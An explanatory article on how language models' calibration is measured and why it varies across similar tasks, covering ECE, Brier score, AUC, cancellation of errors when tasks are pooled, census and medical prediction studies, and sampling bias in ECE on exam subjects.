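# Why a language model's calibration varies across similar tasks, and how far its stated confidence can be trusted

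## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them will be right. A model that gets 60 right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident. The idea comes from forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for weather forecasts expressed as probabilities, and researchers now also use it to evaluate language models.

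Calibration matters because people often use a model's confidence to decide what to do with its answer. A company might process a request automatically when the model is at least 90% confident and otherwise pass it to an employee. If only 70% of the answers above that threshold are right, the rule lets through at least three times as many errors as the company planned for.

### A model and a population of questions

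A single answer is right or wrong, so nobody can check the calibration of one answer. It takes a set of them. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define calibration "with respect to a population". Write C for the model's confidence and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right (or if the event that the model forecasts happens) and 0 if not. The model is calibrated over a population if, for every confidence value r that it uses,

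$$P(Y=1 \mid C=r) = r.$$

The probability on the left is taken over the questions in the population, so a different set of questions can change it even if the model stays the same. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on a quiz where it gets 90% right, but overconfident by 40 points on a harder quiz where it gets 50% right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning about its own definition, which "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions.

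A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies which questions it covers. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters stated an average confidence of about 99% on both of the study's tasks. The study also found that the direction of miscalibration reversed from one task to the other. Cruz and colleagues note that a score cannot in general be calibrated to two different populations at once, so their prompts state which population a person comes from (US residents surveyed in 2018).

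### Where the confidence comes from

The formula does not specify what C is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that token can be used as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" for a question about the capital of France. Nakkiran and colleagues address this by sampling many answers, grouping them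 by meaning and using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence.

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates this statement as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models and found that stated confidence was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with confidence signals derived from the models' internal states and from agreement among repeated answers. These models are small and from an older generation, so the number may not carry over to current ones, but the result is reason enough to treat the signals separately.

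Behaviour covers hedging, expressing doubt and refusing to answer. Chatbot users mostly see this and the stated confidence, because both are in the text, while the token probabilities stay inside the system unless the provider exposes them to programmers. People also respond to cues unrelated to accuracy. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised users' confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

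Users generally can't look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

### The signed gap, ECE and the Brier score

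Let $c_i$ be the confidence on question i, $y_i$ the outcome (1 or 0) and n the number of questions. The simplest measure is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i).$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. Across the question sets of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a signed gap of +9 points. Some papers subtract the other way round, so the sign needs checking in each one. For forecasts of events, a positive gap means that the stated probabilities were too high. If a model gives events a 20% chance and they happen 5% of the time, the gap is +15 points, even though the model was underconfident in the answer "no".

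A signed gap of zero can hide errors at different levels of confidence. Say a model gives 100 answers at 95% and gets 85 right, then gives 100 at 55% and gets 65 right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this by sorting the answers into M bins according to their confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width, and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$:

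$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is the mean confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.10. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and in small samples it is above zero by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The same split works with bins. If O is the contribution of the overconfident bins and U is the contribution of the underconfident ones, then ECE = O + U and G = O − U, so readers can calculate the error in each direction from ECE and G.

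The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Always stating 50% scores 0.25. The score is "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. It does mix two things together, though. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, write it as

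$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(Y{=}1\mid C)-C)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid C)\bigr],$$

a squared calibration error plus the variation in outcomes that remains among cases with the same confidence. A model can have the better Brier score of two and still be the worse calibrated.

### Calibrated and useless

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella, since she gives wet days and dry days the same number. Similarly, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a language model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if it always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

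The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUC but, if half its answers are wrong, a very poor ECE. Its calibration is easy to fix by remapping 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%. Remapping cannot improve the discrimination of a constant forecast, because every answer has the same score.

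Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the constant forecaster in their Qwen models. On 842 questions, they compared verbal labels of confidence, converted to probabilities and recalibrated, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The verbal signal had a lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because its probabilities clustered near the base rate of 28% correct. By the paper's measure, it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as agreement did, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

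Training can also lower ECE without improving AUC, as happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often, without learning which of its answers were wrong.

### How errors on two tasks cancel

A model states 80% confidence in each of its answers to 500 questions from task A and 500 from task B. It gets 95% of the task A questions right and 65% of the task B questions.

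| | Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 500 | 80% | 95% | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Task B | 500 | 80% | 65% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where 475 + 325 = 800 are right. This matches the stated confidence of 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the model is underconfident by 15 points on one task and overconfident by 15 points on the other.

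When the two tasks are pooled, the whole Brier score of 0.16 counts as variation in outcomes and none of it as calibration error. When they are scored separately, 0.0225 of it (0.15 squared) is calibration error. A model that gave the same answers but stated 95% on A and 65% on B would score 0.1375, and its AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. The pooled figure therefore hides the model's failure to tell the easy task from the hard one. Detommaso and colleagues give a more realistic example, a model that is overconfident in its citations for theorems in functional analysis and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated over the two topics together. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within many overlapping groups of questions at once.

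The cancellation only works one way, and the proof is short. Let task t have $n_t$ of the n questions, and use the same fixed bins for every task. For each task and bin, add up the errors:

$$D_{t,m} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{task } t,\ \text{bin } m}(y_i - c_i).$$

The ECE of task t is then $\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_m |D_{t,m}|$. Pooling adds the errors of all tasks within a bin before taking the absolute value. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

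$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m\Bigl|\sum_t D_{t,m}\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m\sum_t |D_{t,m}| = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_t.$$

If all tasks use the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the tasks' ECEs, weighted by task size. The two are equal when no bin combines overconfidence on one task with underconfidence on another. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one task's ECE is as high or higher, but any particular task can have a high ECE even when the pooled ECE is low. If each task has its own bin edges, for example so that every bin holds the same number of answers, the tasks' bins no longer combine into the pooled bins, and the pooled ECE can exceed the average.

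Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, built a model that chooses among fixed options and tested it on 20,044 items from 11 sources. The pooled ECE was 0.016, but the weighted average over sources was 0.035. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical, with signed gaps from −0.07 to +0.09 across the sources. Imam had also used these items to choose between versions of the model, so both ECE figures may be too low, but that does not explain why the pooled figure is less than half the weighted average.

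Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a larger spread in Laya, another model that picks among options. On questions with twelve options, its mean confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. With three to five options it was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 69%. The pooled ECE was 0.073, and the average ECE across groups of questions was 0.143. That average counts each group equally whatever its size, so the inequality does not strictly apply to it, and the smallest groups add considerable noise. The items were also synthetic, with labels from another language model. Still, the opposite errors in the two large groups are larger than chance would explain.

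Overconfidence and underconfidence often cancel when answers are pooled, but not always. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched the answers of twelve language models on four benchmarks for regions of over- and underconfidence, without specifying the regions in advance. Many combinations of model and benchmark had both kinds. In others the model erred mostly in one direction, so pooling would cancel little of the error.

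### What counts as a similar task

Comparing a model's calibration across structurally similar tasks is more informative than comparing it across very different ones. A model could easily be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on writing software, but those tasks differ in so many ways that the comparison would not show what made the difference. Structurally similar tasks share an answer format (say, a choice between two options), a kind of input (say, a description of a person) and a way of asking for the confidence, and differ in one respect. That difference is never perfectly isolated, since changing the subject usually changes the difficulty somewhat too.

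Seven such comparisons follow. In the first, Cruz and colleagues used US census records and changed the fact to predict, such as income or employment, while keeping the description of the person and the two-option question. The second keeps the multiple-choice format of exam questions and changes the subject or the language. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found a pooled ECE of 0.02 over five subjects and a higher ECE in each subject alone. The third changes only how hard the questions are, and the fourth moves a yes-or-no forecast from one field to another. Only the fifth changes the way of asking, by rewording the question or the request for a confidence while the fact at issue stays the same. The sixth keeps a phrase such as "fairly confident" and changes the set of questions it is applied to. The seventh takes models that developers have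 trained to be calibrated and compares their calibration on the tasks used in that training with their calibration on tasks left out of it.

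## Predicting different facts about the same people

Given a person's age, schooling, marital status and other facts from a census record, a language model can estimate the chance that the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, or the chance that they moved house in the past year. Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models from 2023 and 2024 five such questions. Some of the models were nearly calibrated on one question and off by more than 20 points on another.

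Two people with the same age, job and schooling can have different incomes, so even a model with unlimited knowledge couldn't be sure of a person's income from those facts. A calibrated model therefore has to give many people a probability somewhere in the middle on a census question, whereas it can justifiably put 99% on one option in an exam question if it knows the subject.

### Five questions about census respondents

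The records come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Cruz and colleagues' software package, folktexts, turns each record into a list of short sentences ("Age is: 50 years old") and adds a question. The five standard targets are whether the person's income is above 50,000 dollars, whether they have a job, whether they moved in the past year, whether their commute takes more than 20 minutes, and whether they have public health insurance. The models answered "zero-shot", meaning without first seeing any examples with answers.

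The people are only roughly the same from one target to the next. For example, the address question covers 18- to 35-year-olds, while the insurance question covers people under 65 with incomes below 30,000 dollars. The number of facts in each description also ranges from 10 to 20, depending on the target. But every model was tested on the same kind of records for a given target, so a population that is harder to predict can't by itself explain why two models swap ranks between targets.

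Cruz and colleagues got a probability out of each model in two ways. The first is multiple choice with two lettered options. If $P(\text{yes})$ and $P(\text{no})$ are the token probabilities of the letters for the two outcomes, the estimate is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

When the program asks a multiple-choice question, it presents the options in both orders and averages the results, because models tend to favour an option for its position. The program can also ask for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. It supplies "0." and the model continues with two digits, so the result is a stated confidence. In both cases, expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the estimates and how often the event happened.

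The table gives the ECE of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. All three are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions.

| Target | GPT-4o mini, choice | GPT-4o mini, number | Llama 3 70B, choice | Llama 3 70B, number | Mixtral 8x22B, choice | Mixtral 8x22B, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
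| Employment | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Address change | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Commute | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Public insurance | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When the three models stated their confidence as a number, GPT-4o mini was the best calibrated on income (0.05) and Llama 3 70B was by far the worst (0.25). On employment the two changed places, with 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.05 for Llama. Income is the package's default task, so a user might well test only that one and pick GPT-4o mini, which was the worst calibrated of the three on three of the other four targets.

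Multiple choice gives a different order again. Llama has the highest ECE on income and the lowest on everything else. Asking for a number lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and target in the table, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini improved by 19 points on income and by only 4 on address change. (Other changes of wording also shift calibration, and a later section deals with them.)

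For comparison, Cruz and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on 0.6 to 2.9 million labelled records per target. Its ECE was 0.02 or lower on all five targets. The records therefore allow good calibration on all of them, so the language models' calibration errors come from the models themselves.

### Low error with almost no information

Llama's ECE was 0.05 on both employment and address change, but its predictions were much more useful on employment. Its AUC there was 0.88, slightly better than the 0.86 of a logistic regression that Cruz and colleagues trained on millions of records. On address change its AUC was 0.52, barely above chance.

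The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. About 27% of the people in the address task had moved, so a forecaster who gave everyone a 27% chance would score 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197. Llama scored 0.20, so its estimates were no more useful than that one number. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.74 with the same records, which shows that they contain information about who moves.

The smallest model in the study, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, is an even clearer case. With numeric prompting, it had an ECE of 0.02 on address change, the lowest of all 17 models, and an AUC of 0.50. On income, its AUC was also 0.50, but its ECE was 0.28. Its income scores are consistent with giving nearly everyone a chance of about 65%, when the true share is 37%. The model seems to have been unable to distinguish between people on either target, and the number it repeated happened to be close to the base rate for address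 change.

Cruz and colleagues point out that at least one model was remarkably well calibrated on each target, though not the same model each time. But with numeric prompting, the model with the lowest ECE on three of the five targets was a Gemma model with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.57. The best-calibrated model separated people reasonably well only on income and public insurance. Knowing which of the 17 models to choose would also have required labelled records.

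A model with a high ECE can still be useful. GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.23 on employment, but its AUC was 0.80. Its Brier score was 0.23, of which at least 0.05 (the ECE squared) was calibration error that a correction could in principle remove.

### What instruction tuning does

Cruz and colleagues tested eight models, each in a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version. On multiple-choice questions about income, the base models gave nearly everyone a probability around 0.5, while the tuned versions often gave values close to 0 or 1. With tuning, Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 7 points to overconfident by 22. Its AUC stayed at 0.86, so tuning made its answers more extreme but no better at separating high earners from low earners.

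The tuned models did adjust their estimates somewhat to the amount of evidence. In one experiment, Cruz and colleagues started with two facts about each person, place of birth and race, and then added more, two at a time. Those first two facts don't predict income well, and both the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B gave less extreme estimates when they had fewer facts. But at every step, the tuned version's estimates were much more spread out than the base version's.

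Cruz and colleagues write that instruction tuning generally worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions. In their tables, it did so for 29 of the 40 combinations of model and target, but the effect again depended on the target. ECE rose in all eight models on commuting time, while on public insurance it rose in four and fell in four. Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.07 on employment but rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on income.

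The overconfidence also depends on how the question is asked. When asked for a number, the tuned models showed almost no bias on income on average, and the base models were now more overconfident than the tuned ones. A tuned model that gives 0.98 through its letter probabilities may write 0.70 when asked for the probability. But the models used only a few different numbers, so many people got the same score, and AUC fell slightly on four of the five targets.

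### Gaps between racial groups

A model's calibration can also vary between groups of people when it predicts the same fact about all of them. On the income question, Cruz and colleagues drew separate calibration curves for Asian, Black and white respondents, the three largest racial groups in the data. With the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, Black people received scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual frequency of high income. With the tuned Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. An employer or lender who applied one score threshold to everybody would hold Black applicants to a higher standard.

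These two models were the worst cases. Most of the other tuned models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and GPT-4o mini's gaps shrank when it gave a number. The models also made little use of the race entry itself. Shuffling it among the records lowered AUC less than shuffling any other fact. This suggests that deleting the entry might not remove the gap, although AUC measures only how the scores rank people, not the level of the scores.

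For base models, the signed gap ran the other way and favoured Black respondents. Cruz and colleagues suggest a reason. Suppose a model gives everybody a 50% chance of a high income. Its signed gap is zero in a group where 50% have one, but it overestimates by 20 points in a group where 30% do. The poorer group gets more generous scores even if the model doesn't use race. Comparing signed gaps alone can therefore be misleading, and Cruz and colleagues also compare people at the same score. They don't present any of this as a full fairness audit.

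### When the overall level is wrong

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from five targets in one survey to 31 tables of data, on subjects ranging from taxi rides and bank marketing to mushrooms and intensive care. Ren and colleagues took up to 1,000 rows from each table, turned them into text with folktexts and read the probabilities off multiple-choice answers. Each table comes with an intended outcome to predict, such as whether a hospital patient dies. They also hid other columns in turn and had the model predict those from the rest. The model had to predict whether a value was above the median if the column was numeric, or whether it was the most common one if the column was categorical. These 285 additional tasks brought the total to 316.

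On the 31 original outcomes, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, a larger model, also had a median ECE of 0.17, although it was much better at ranking than Llama, with a median AUC of 0.82 against 0.71. On one table, where the task was to predict which customers of a bank would open a term deposit, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.85 and GPT-4o mini only 0.68, yet GPT-4o's ECE was four times as high (0.46 against 0.11).

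On three targets from one US health survey in the collection, GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.15 for diabetes, 0.46 for high blood pressure and 0.42 for high cholesterol. It was somewhat better at ranking people on the last two, so a lack of relevant knowledge doesn't obviously explain their higher ECE. Its calibration varied much less across cities when it predicted long taxi rides, with an ECE of 0.08 in Bogotá, 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.10 in Quito. But calibration can also vary widely between datasets with the same target. GPT-4o's ECE on diabetes was 0.09 in the health survey and 0.54 in another table of lifestyle data.

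Ren and colleagues also looked at the direction of the errors. A calibration curve plots how often an event happens against the probability the model gives, so perfect calibration is the diagonal line. An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too extreme. Its curve crosses the diagonal because the event happens more often than predicted when the probability is low and less often when it is high. But many of the curves Ren and colleagues found lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, which means the model's probabilities were too low for almost everyone or too high for almost everyone.

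Two small examples show the difference. Suppose a model gives half of a group a 50% risk and the other half an 80% risk, when the true rates are 20% and 50%. Its level is wrong. Now write the risks as odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The model's odds are 1 and 4, and the true odds are 1/4 and 1. Dividing all the model's odds by four corrects both estimates. If another model gives 10% and 90% when the true rates are 30% and 70%, no single factor will do, because one estimate has to rise and the other to fall. Its estimates need to move closer together. A common correction handles both kinds of error with two numbers,

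$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{b},$$

where r is the model's estimate and p the corrected one. The factor k shifts the level. The exponent b changes the spread, and a value below 1 makes the estimates less extreme. As long as b is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC.

Ren and colleagues write that their findings contradict the earlier picture of overconfident models, but the disagreement is partly about definition. Cruz and colleagues measured overconfidence as the confidence in the likelier answer minus the accuracy. If a model gives everyone a 90% chance of an event that happens to 40% of them, it counts as overconfident by 50 points. If it gives everyone a 40% chance of an event that happens to 10%, then "no" is the likelier answer, with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the model counts as underconfident by 30 points. In both cases the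 model has simply overestimated how common the event is. However, the clusters of scores near 0 and 1 that Cruz and colleagues observed don't result from this definition, and a model can both produce such clusters and overestimate how common an event is.

A wrong level is easier to detect than the other errors. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, which here is the difference between the model's average estimate and the base rate. Someone who knows the base rate can therefore find a lower limit for the ECE without knowing any individual outcomes. Among the young adults in the census task, 27% had moved, so a model whose estimates for them average 50% has an ECE of at least 0.23. A model whose average matches the base rate can still be poorly calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

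### Guessing in advance where a model will do well

People mostly use a language model for predictions when they have no labelled data, so Ren and colleagues asked how much we can know in advance about a model's performance on a new task. Their answer concerns AUC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration.

A model's average AUC on the other columns of a table was a poor guide to its AUC on the main outcome, for all four models tested. A model that can predict a person's job and schooling, for example, may still be bad at predicting their income. Many tables contained some columns on which GPT-4o mini did worse than chance and others on which its AUC was above 0.9. The table a task came from explained only 19% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B.

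Some columns are harder for any method to predict, which explains part of the variation. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on labelled rows. The table a column came from then explained 53% of the variance in this ratio for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama, so a model's skill relative to what is achievable does seem to depend on the subject area. But the unadjusted AUC matters more than the ratio to a user who needs good predictions, because a model that does about as well as possible on a nearly unpredictable column is still of little use.

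Asking the models how well they would do was not much better. Ren and colleagues described each task to the models and asked them to predict their own AUC and to rate their confidence on scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 1. The smaller models' ratings were unrelated to their actual performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its performance, but less so than the best signals drawn from its answers.

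The best single signal of a model's AUC on a task was how much its estimates varied from person to person. A model that gives nearly everybody the same probability usually can't tell them apart. Over the 31 original tasks, the standard deviation of the estimates explained about 60% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. For GPT-4o mini, tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks. There were clear exceptions, and promising estimates cluster near 0 and 1 for GPT-4o mini but spread broadly for Llama. Ren and colleagues recommend using the signal to rule out unpromising tasks, not to replace a test on labelled data.

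The estimates can also help decide which individual cases to leave to a person. Answers with a probability near 0 or 1 were usually more accurate than those near the middle, even where the probabilities were far off. This pattern was most reliable on tasks the model was good at. On the tasks where it performed worst, answers near 0 or 1 were no more accurate than the others, or were even less accurate.

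None of these signals can replace a calibration check. In the results Ren and colleagues published for GPT-4o mini, the 11 tasks with an AUC above 0.85 have a median ECE of 0.19, with a range of 0.05 to 0.42. The 9 tasks with an AUC below 0.60 have a median ECE of 0.20. How well the model ranks people on a task therefore gives almost no indication of how far off its probabilities are.

Another model's results don't help much in predicting calibration either. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B tend to rank well on the same tasks, and one model's AUC explains about half of the variance in the other's. For ECE, the share is only about 5%. The 5% figure is rough because there are only 31 tasks, but the contrast is large. The reason may be that ranking depends mainly on knowledge the models share, while the level of the probabilities depends more on how each was trained.

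The tables behind all these results are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Ren and colleagues argue that the models can't have memorized the rows outright, since they failed on so many columns. Still, the signals might work differently on private data.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models above are old, and the closest repeat with a 2026 model uses hospital patients instead of census respondents. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) took a small model descended from Qwen3.5-9B and adapted it to medicine. The model gives a probability for each option without writing any text. They tested it on six patient outcomes, including death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days.

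For deaths in hospital, the model's AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.902 for an XGBoost model trained on the hospital's own records. But its ECE was 0.286. Most hospital patients survive, so with an average error of 29 percentage points, the model must have greatly overestimated the risk. This is an extreme case of the wrong overall level that Ren and colleagues described. Lee and colleagues reduced the ECE to 0.007 with a two-parameter correction that needs 50 to 200 labelled patients and doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk.

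MedJev had an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, so those results would not have revealed its worse calibration on patients. How well it ranked patients also depended on what it was predicting. When it predicted at emergency department triage who would be admitted, its AUC was 0.745, compared with 0.809 for a trained model. However, MedJev is a small specialist model, and its makers adapted it with notes from the same database as the test patients, which may have helped its ranking.

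*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) had frontier models estimate how long cancer patients would live. Their estimates were realistic overall but of limited use for telling which patients in a group would live longer. Methods trained for the purpose were generally better. The models' estimates were calibrated for some groups of patients but not others, although they were estimating survival time in every group.

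Opinion surveys are closer to the census task. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) had Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss predict some of each respondent's answers to a Mandarin-language election survey from that person's other answers. It measured accuracy, not calibration, but accuracy varied with the topic in a similar way. On which party is more competent, the language models averaged 67%, about the same as a trained random forest (66%). On relations across the Taiwan Strait, they got 59% and the random forest got 71%. The respondents were the same, so the language models were missing something specific to cross-strait relations.

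*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) used models like MedJev's, which return a probability for every option, as stand-ins for survey respondents. Giving the models a description of a person improved their forecast of that person's answers by only 1.0%. Mixing the models' probabilities with the population's actual distribution of answers removed most of the forecast error. The models thus captured little about individuals, and population figures could correct most of their errors, much like Llama 3 70B's errors about people moving house.

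Recalibrated confidence can also be nearly uninformative, as results from a newer general-purpose model show. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged properties of texts, such as politeness or formality, and stated its confidence. These are judgements about texts rather than predictions about people, but again only the property changes. On three of the datasets, its ECE was 0.32, 0.43 and 0.69, and a standard recalibration reduced all three to 0.06 or less. On the first two, however, the Brier score after recalibration was still 0.25 and 0.24, about what a model would get by stating 50% every time.

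## The same exam format across subjects and languages

Exams make it easy to compare a model's calibration across subjects because the format stays the same. MMLU, a widely used test of language models, has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as abstract algebra, law and high school physics.

Li and colleagues measured the calibration of LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, on MMLU, using the probability of the option it chose as its confidence. The ECE over all subjects was lower than in most single subjects. In their example, five subjects had a pooled ECE of 0.02, but virology, the worst of the five, had an ECE of about 0.07.

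Li and colleagues attribute the lower pooled figures to calibration errors in different subjects cancelling out. But each subject also has far fewer questions than the pool, and a small sample raises the measured ECE even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

### How high ECE is by chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, each with about 80% confidence, and someone sorts the answers into ten bins of ten. On average eight answers per bin will be right, but some bins will have six or seven and others nine or ten. ECE counts departures from eight in either direction as error, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

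Their average size follows from basic statistics. If a bin holds k answers and each is right with probability p, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. With n questions in M bins of equal size, k is n/M and every bin has the same expected error, so

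$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}.$$

For 100 questions, ten bins and 80% confidence, this comes to 0.8 × 0.126, or 0.10 (the exact binomial calculation gives 0.097). With 10,000 questions it is 0.01, because a hundred times as many questions make the expected error ten times smaller. Using more bins increases the expected error because each bin holds fewer answers.

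The next table applies the formula to MMLU, whose 14,000 questions average about 246 per subject. Each figure is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence would show on average.

| Set of questions | Number | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average subject | 246 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Five average subjects | 1,230 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
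| All of MMLU | 14,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 on the five subjects together and 0.06 on each one. Li and colleagues reported 0.02 for the five together and 0.07 for virology. Virology was also the worst of the five, and the highest of five noisy values tends to exceed the expected value for a single subject. By the same approximation, a perfectly calibrated model's worst ECE on five average-sized subjects would be about 0.08 with ten bins and 0.06 with five. Li and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin but don't say how many bins they used, and virology may be larger or smaller than the average subject. Still, for any likely bin count and subject size, chance alone could produce most or all of the contrast in their example.

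The same goes for the finding that the pooled ECE was lower than that of most subjects, because any model equally well calibrated in all 57 subjects would also produce this result. We can't tell from these comparisons whether LLaMA-65B was well calibrated in each subject.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins, and the measured calibration error was consistently well above zero. This upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and the example with 100 questions shows why. If the model states 80% but is right 70% of the time, its true error is 0.10 and its expected ECE is about 0.14. If it is right only 50% of the time, both are 0.30, because nearly every bin errs in the same direction and the random ups and downs cancel. On a few hundred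 questions, an ECE of 0.40 is therefore clear evidence of miscalibration, but an ECE of 0.07 is hard to interpret.

In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), DeepSeek-8B's expected calibration error varied much more between random sets of 50 questions than between sets of 500. Part of that difference is artificial, because all the sets came from the same 771 questions, so the large ones overlapped heavily.

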